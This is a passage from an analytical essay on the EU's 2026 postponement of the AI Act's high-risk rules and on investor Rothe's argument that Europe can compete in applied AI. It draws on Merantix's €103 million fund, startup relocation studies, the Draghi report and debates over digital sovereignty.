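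The EU at first refused a pause and promised only to simplify its rules. Then in September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness Kilian and Rothe had cited, called for the high-risk stage to be paused. He was fairly positive about the parts already in force, saying that the bans had caused no major complications and that guidelines and codes of practice had made responsibilities clearer (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*).

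### What the EU changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The Commission would have decided when the rules began. The German AI Association objected that companies could not plan around such a decision, and asked for fixed dates. Parliament and the Council agreed to fixed dates and adopted the package in June 2026. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

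| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI (regulatory sandboxes) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
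| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement did not affect the original bans, which have applied since February 2025, or the duties of general-purpose model developers.

The law also made some duties lighter. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simpler quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The definition of a safety component is narrower, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient should not count as one.

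The association got the dates it wanted but lost on other points. It had asked for the dates to move automatically if standards were late, but the law has no such mechanism. It had also wanted to abolish registration for companies that claim an exemption from the high-risk class. The EU kept registration and shortened the form.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. This is largely right for a startup that sells hiring software, because most of its duties are unchanged except that they start 16 months later. It is less true for machinery makers, whose AI will mostly come under their own industry's rules.

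Whether the extra time helps will depend on the standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's research service. Kilian's complaint of May 2025 was therefore still mostly valid. The hiring startup now knows when it has to comply, but it can't yet look up which tests would prove that its software is accurate enough.

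## Whether Europe can compete in AI

Rothe made his fullest case for European AI in the March 2025 opinion piece with Kilian. They wrote it to persuade founders and investors to build in Europe, and only part of it is about the AI Act.

### The argument of March 2025

In the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, Vance attacked European regulation, and Trump threatened the EU with 25% tariffs and rebuked Ukraine's president in the Oval Office. Kilian and Rothe thought this hostility had given European startups a solidarity they badly needed. They concluded that Europe now had a "moral obligation" to build the next wave of AI companies itself.

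Kilian and Rothe argued that Europe could compete because of its talent, its research institutions and its knowledge of industries that can readily apply AI, such as logistics, manufacturing, chemicals and health care. They wrote that AI "isn't just about flashy large language models", chips or the rivalry between the US and China. They cared about where people could use it to the greatest benefit. They also expected American cuts to research budgets to send scientists to Europe.

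They thought Brussels was already changing course, citing InvestAI, an EU initiative to put €200 billion into AI, and the Commission's goal of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for companies in general and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. They also predicted that American AI laws would come to resemble Europe's to some extent, so companies would gain less by moving. In their view, the best entrepreneurs would build despite regulation and see an opportunity in Europe's struggling car and energy-intensive industries.

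They were right about the direction of regulation, since the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in 2026. InvestAI has made much slower progress.

According to MCML's summary of Rothe's August 2025 podcast, basic AI models are increasingly common knowledge and readily available, so success depends on combining AI with a deep understanding of an industry. The opinion piece leaves out this premise, but the rest of the argument depends on it. If every company can get a good model, the scarce resource is knowledge of how a factory or a hospital works, which Europe has plenty of. That knowledge is worth less if the owners of the best models can restrict access or raise prices.

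### The €103 million fund

Merantix Capital's June 2026 fund backs the same idea. It is more than three times the size of the first fund, which invested only in companies from Merantix's own studio. Half of the new fund goes to founders who start working with Merantix before they have settled on an idea, and half goes directly to young startups elsewhere in Europe. Stanciuc reported that the firm plans about 40 investments of roughly €1 million to €3 million each.

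The target industries closely match the list in the opinion piece: logistics, manufacturing, energy, finance, healthcare, life sciences and robotics, along with business software. Rothe said Europe had lacked the "connective tissue" between industry and AI startups, according to EU-Startups' *German VC Merantix Capital closes €103 million fund for early-stage AI startups* (2026). In a joint statement quoted in Chowdhry's *Merantix Capital Raises €103 Million AI Fund To Back Early-Stage European Startups*, Rothe and his co-founder Locher said that "the technology exists" and that Europe has the talent to build global AI champions.

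The first investments fit the thesis fairly well. Arqh works on logistics and Outpost Bio applies AI to human microbiology. Droidrun is an exception because it builds general-purpose infrastructure for AI agents on mobile devices.

Some of the fund's investors are also possible customers. Tech.eu's *Merantix Capital launches EUR103M fund for early stage European AI startups* (2026) names Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts and warehouse equipment, and KPMG Germany. Such companies also get access to startups and selected pilot projects when they invest. This helps a startup make its first sale, but a sale to an investor is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer with no stake in the startup.

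The thesis also fits what Rothe's firm can afford. Mario Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), cites an estimate that training a single next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, about ten times the size of Merantix's whole fund. Merantix could not have funded such a model, though that doesn't make Rothe wrong to play down large language models.

### Is Europe ahead in applied AI?

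Nicole Lemke tested something close to Rothe's thesis in *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a paper for the think tank interface. Lemke sorted 24,468 active AI startups from the EU, Switzerland, the UK and the US by the market they serve, and compared the five markets in which EU startups are most active. The US had more startups than the EU in four: general business software, healthcare and life sciences, finance and insurance, and research tools. The EU led only in manufacturing and supply chain. The data probably undercount American startups, so the US lead may be larger.

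This supports one part of Rothe's thesis and weakens another. Germany was the only country with a strong specialisation in any of the five markets, in its case manufacturing and supply chain, so a Berlin investor seeking companies that improve factories and warehouses is looking in the right place. But healthcare, which Rothe has called one of the most rewarding fields, accounts for only 11% of German AI startups, compared with 14% in the EU as a whole and 15% in the US. German hospitals and research institutes have not so far produced an unusual number of health AI companies.

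Counting startups is a crude test because it ignores how many customers each one has. But it does show where founders see opportunities, and outside manufacturing, Europe has not attracted more founders than America has, despite its industrial knowledge.

European customers may be part of the reason. In 2023, 30% of large businesses in the EU had adopted AI but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones, according to *The future of European competitiveness*. Founders who had moved abroad told the European Investment Bank that American companies adopt new technology more readily, which brings startups revenue sooner and gives them more real-world testing, according to Science|Business, a research policy news service. This supports Rothe's diagnosis that the link between industry and startups is missing, and it means that having great industrial companies nearby is not much of an advantage to startups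 until those companies buy their products.

### The companies that moved abroad

Kilian and Rothe wrote that, according to Draghi, one third of Europe's "unicorns" (startups that reach a value of more than $1 billion) had relocated abroad, mostly to the US, because of regulatory and financial concerns. Draghi's report says that 40 of the 147 unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. That is 27%, or about nine companies fewer than one third.

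Their account of the causes is closer to the source. In his foreword, excerpted in geopolitique.eu's *Draghi's Report* (2024), Draghi blamed "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" for holding back growing companies, and wrote that many founders therefore turned to American investors. In the body of the report, however, he gave the figure while discussing the fragmented single market. The period it covers also ended before the AI Act became law. A company that expands from Germany to France and Italy faces new rules and authorities each time, while one in the US can reach a huge market more easily.

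Startups also move less often, and less completely, than the unicorn figure suggests. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the share of European startups with venture capital that relocate at 3.3% to 4.3%. Of those, 97% kept some operations at home. Michiel Scheffer, president of the European Innovation Council, the EU's main funder of innovative startups, told Science|Business that there were "a lot of urban legends" about startups leaving.

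The two sets of figures are compatible, since the most successful companies are the most likely to leave. That is the worse problem for an investor, because a venture fund usually earns most of its return from a few very successful companies. Europe's economy also gains most from these companies.

The best evidence on why companies move comes from the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), which draws on 71 usable interviews, mostly with founders and executives of companies that had moved. Their main reason was access to markets and funding. More flexible regulation was among the other common reasons, so Kilian and Rothe's point about regulation has some basis. The most significant immediate trigger was that American investors often prefer or require the companies they back to have a base in the US. All the companies interviewed kept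 their engineers and research in the EU.

The study is limited because founders who left can't tell us why others stayed. But the finding about engineers supports Rothe's claim that Europe has the talent. Vasco Pereira da Silva of the lobby group Allied for Startups drew a less cheerful conclusion from it, telling Science|Business that Europe is "losing control over where value is captured". A company can employ hundreds of people in Berlin while its owners, head office and much of its profit are in America.

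Rothe's choice of industries offers some protection against relocation. Domnick and colleagues found that manufacturing startups relocate less often than companies with few physical assets. Life science startups, which Merantix also backs, relocate more often, though.

### Capital, markets and computing power

Europe's wider lag in technology also predates the Act. The EU's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%, according to *The future of European competitiveness*. Kilian and Rothe blamed a decade of technology regulation, which fits these dates better than the Act alone does, but other explanations also fit.

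One obstacle is funding. American companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Draghi doubted that a shortage of investors fully explains this gap. He argued that companies in a fragmented market have weaker growth prospects, so they ask for less capital. If he is right, letting startups sell across the EU under the same rules will help more than adding venture funds.

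Merantix's fund also invests too early in a company's life to close the funding gap. Europe's bigger problem comes after a company has raised its first few million euros, when it needs perhaps €50 million or €100 million to expand and can find that amount most easily in America. The EU's new Scaleup Europe Fund, which has a target of €5 billion, is meant for this stage.

Access to computing power may also limit Europe's ability to compete. Draghi warned that smaller and less well-funded European companies may struggle to compete for the chips that large models need. This matters much more for a company that trains such models than for one that adapts them for use in a warehouse.

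Draghi does partly blame regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and thought that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply. His example from the AI Act was the compute threshold for general-purpose models, which hardly affects the companies Rothe funds. On the whole, Draghi supports Kilian and Rothe's complaint about regulation in general but offers little evidence against the AI Act in particular.

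Draghi also agreed with Kilian and Rothe about applications. He proposed a plan to speed up AI in ten industries, including carmaking, robotics, energy and healthcare, under which companies would pool their data to train models. But he also wanted much more public computing capacity, which Kilian and Rothe did not discuss beyond praising InvestAI.

A gloomier view is that Europe has already lost. Draghi himself thought it too late for the EU to build challengers to the large American cloud companies, because the investment would be too great. The same argument could apply to the most capable AI models. In late 2026, the strongest public ones come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lemke points out that AI markets tend to reward the winner heavily, so early leads may last longer than in older industries.

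This argument is persuasive about models but less so about applications. Even if a new general model can describe an X-ray, somebody still has to test it, get it approved and connect it to the hospital's machines before it can replace certified screening software. Business software is much easier to replace. If a general model can read a company's documents and write its reports, a startup that sells only those functions has little left to offer.

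### Dependence on foreign models

Rothe's strategy would leave Europe dependent on others for general-purpose models unless someone else in Europe builds them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what Europeans mean by technological sovereignty. In *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026) include the ability to develop key technologies as well as to use them. According to Reuters' *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says* (2025), Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, similarly wanted Europe to take part "as players" and not as customers, though without turning away from American providers completely. If Europe only applied American models, it would not be sovereign in the first sense, and it would meet Wildberger's aim only in part, because it would compete in applications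 but remain a customer for models.

The opinion piece does not use the word "sovereignty", and Rothe is not known to have said elsewhere how far Europe can safely rely on foreign models. His association did defend European model developers in 2023.

The biggest weakness in the argument is that it takes access to AI models for granted, even though Kilian and Rothe start from the premise that the US has become hostile. If an American government is willing to use tariffs against Europe, it might also restrict access to American models, and a German logistics startup built on one of them could lose its product overnight.

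Rothe could reply that a startup can design its product to switch between suppliers' models, although switching between American suppliers would not help against an American export ban. He could also reply that many industrial products don't need a frontier model. For example, a company can use its own data and modest computing power to train a small model that finds cracks in metal parts. Lemke found that the launch of ChatGPT produced a much smaller rise in new startups in manufacturing and healthcare than in business software, and took this as a sign that manufacturing and healthcare companies still use a variety of AI methods. Dependence on American suppliers is therefore probably weakest in the industries Rothe likes best, at least for now.

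EU leaders have taken the problem more seriously than the opinion piece does. Before they met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, a European Council note listed Europe's reliance on overseas suppliers of computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). At the meeting, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for around €30 billion. She said technological sovereignty more broadly would require at least €500 billion in investment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

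These are still mostly plans. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactories are not yet fully under way because member states are fighting over how much the EU's 2028–2034 budget should spend on competitiveness. The gigafactories were part of InvestAI, the initiative that Kilian and Rothe had cited 20 months earlier as proof that times were changing.

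Even finished gigafactories would remove only some of Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Their advanced chips would still come largely from abroad. Startups that adapt existing models would become less dependent on American ones only if a European developer used the new capacity to train a model good enough to replace them.
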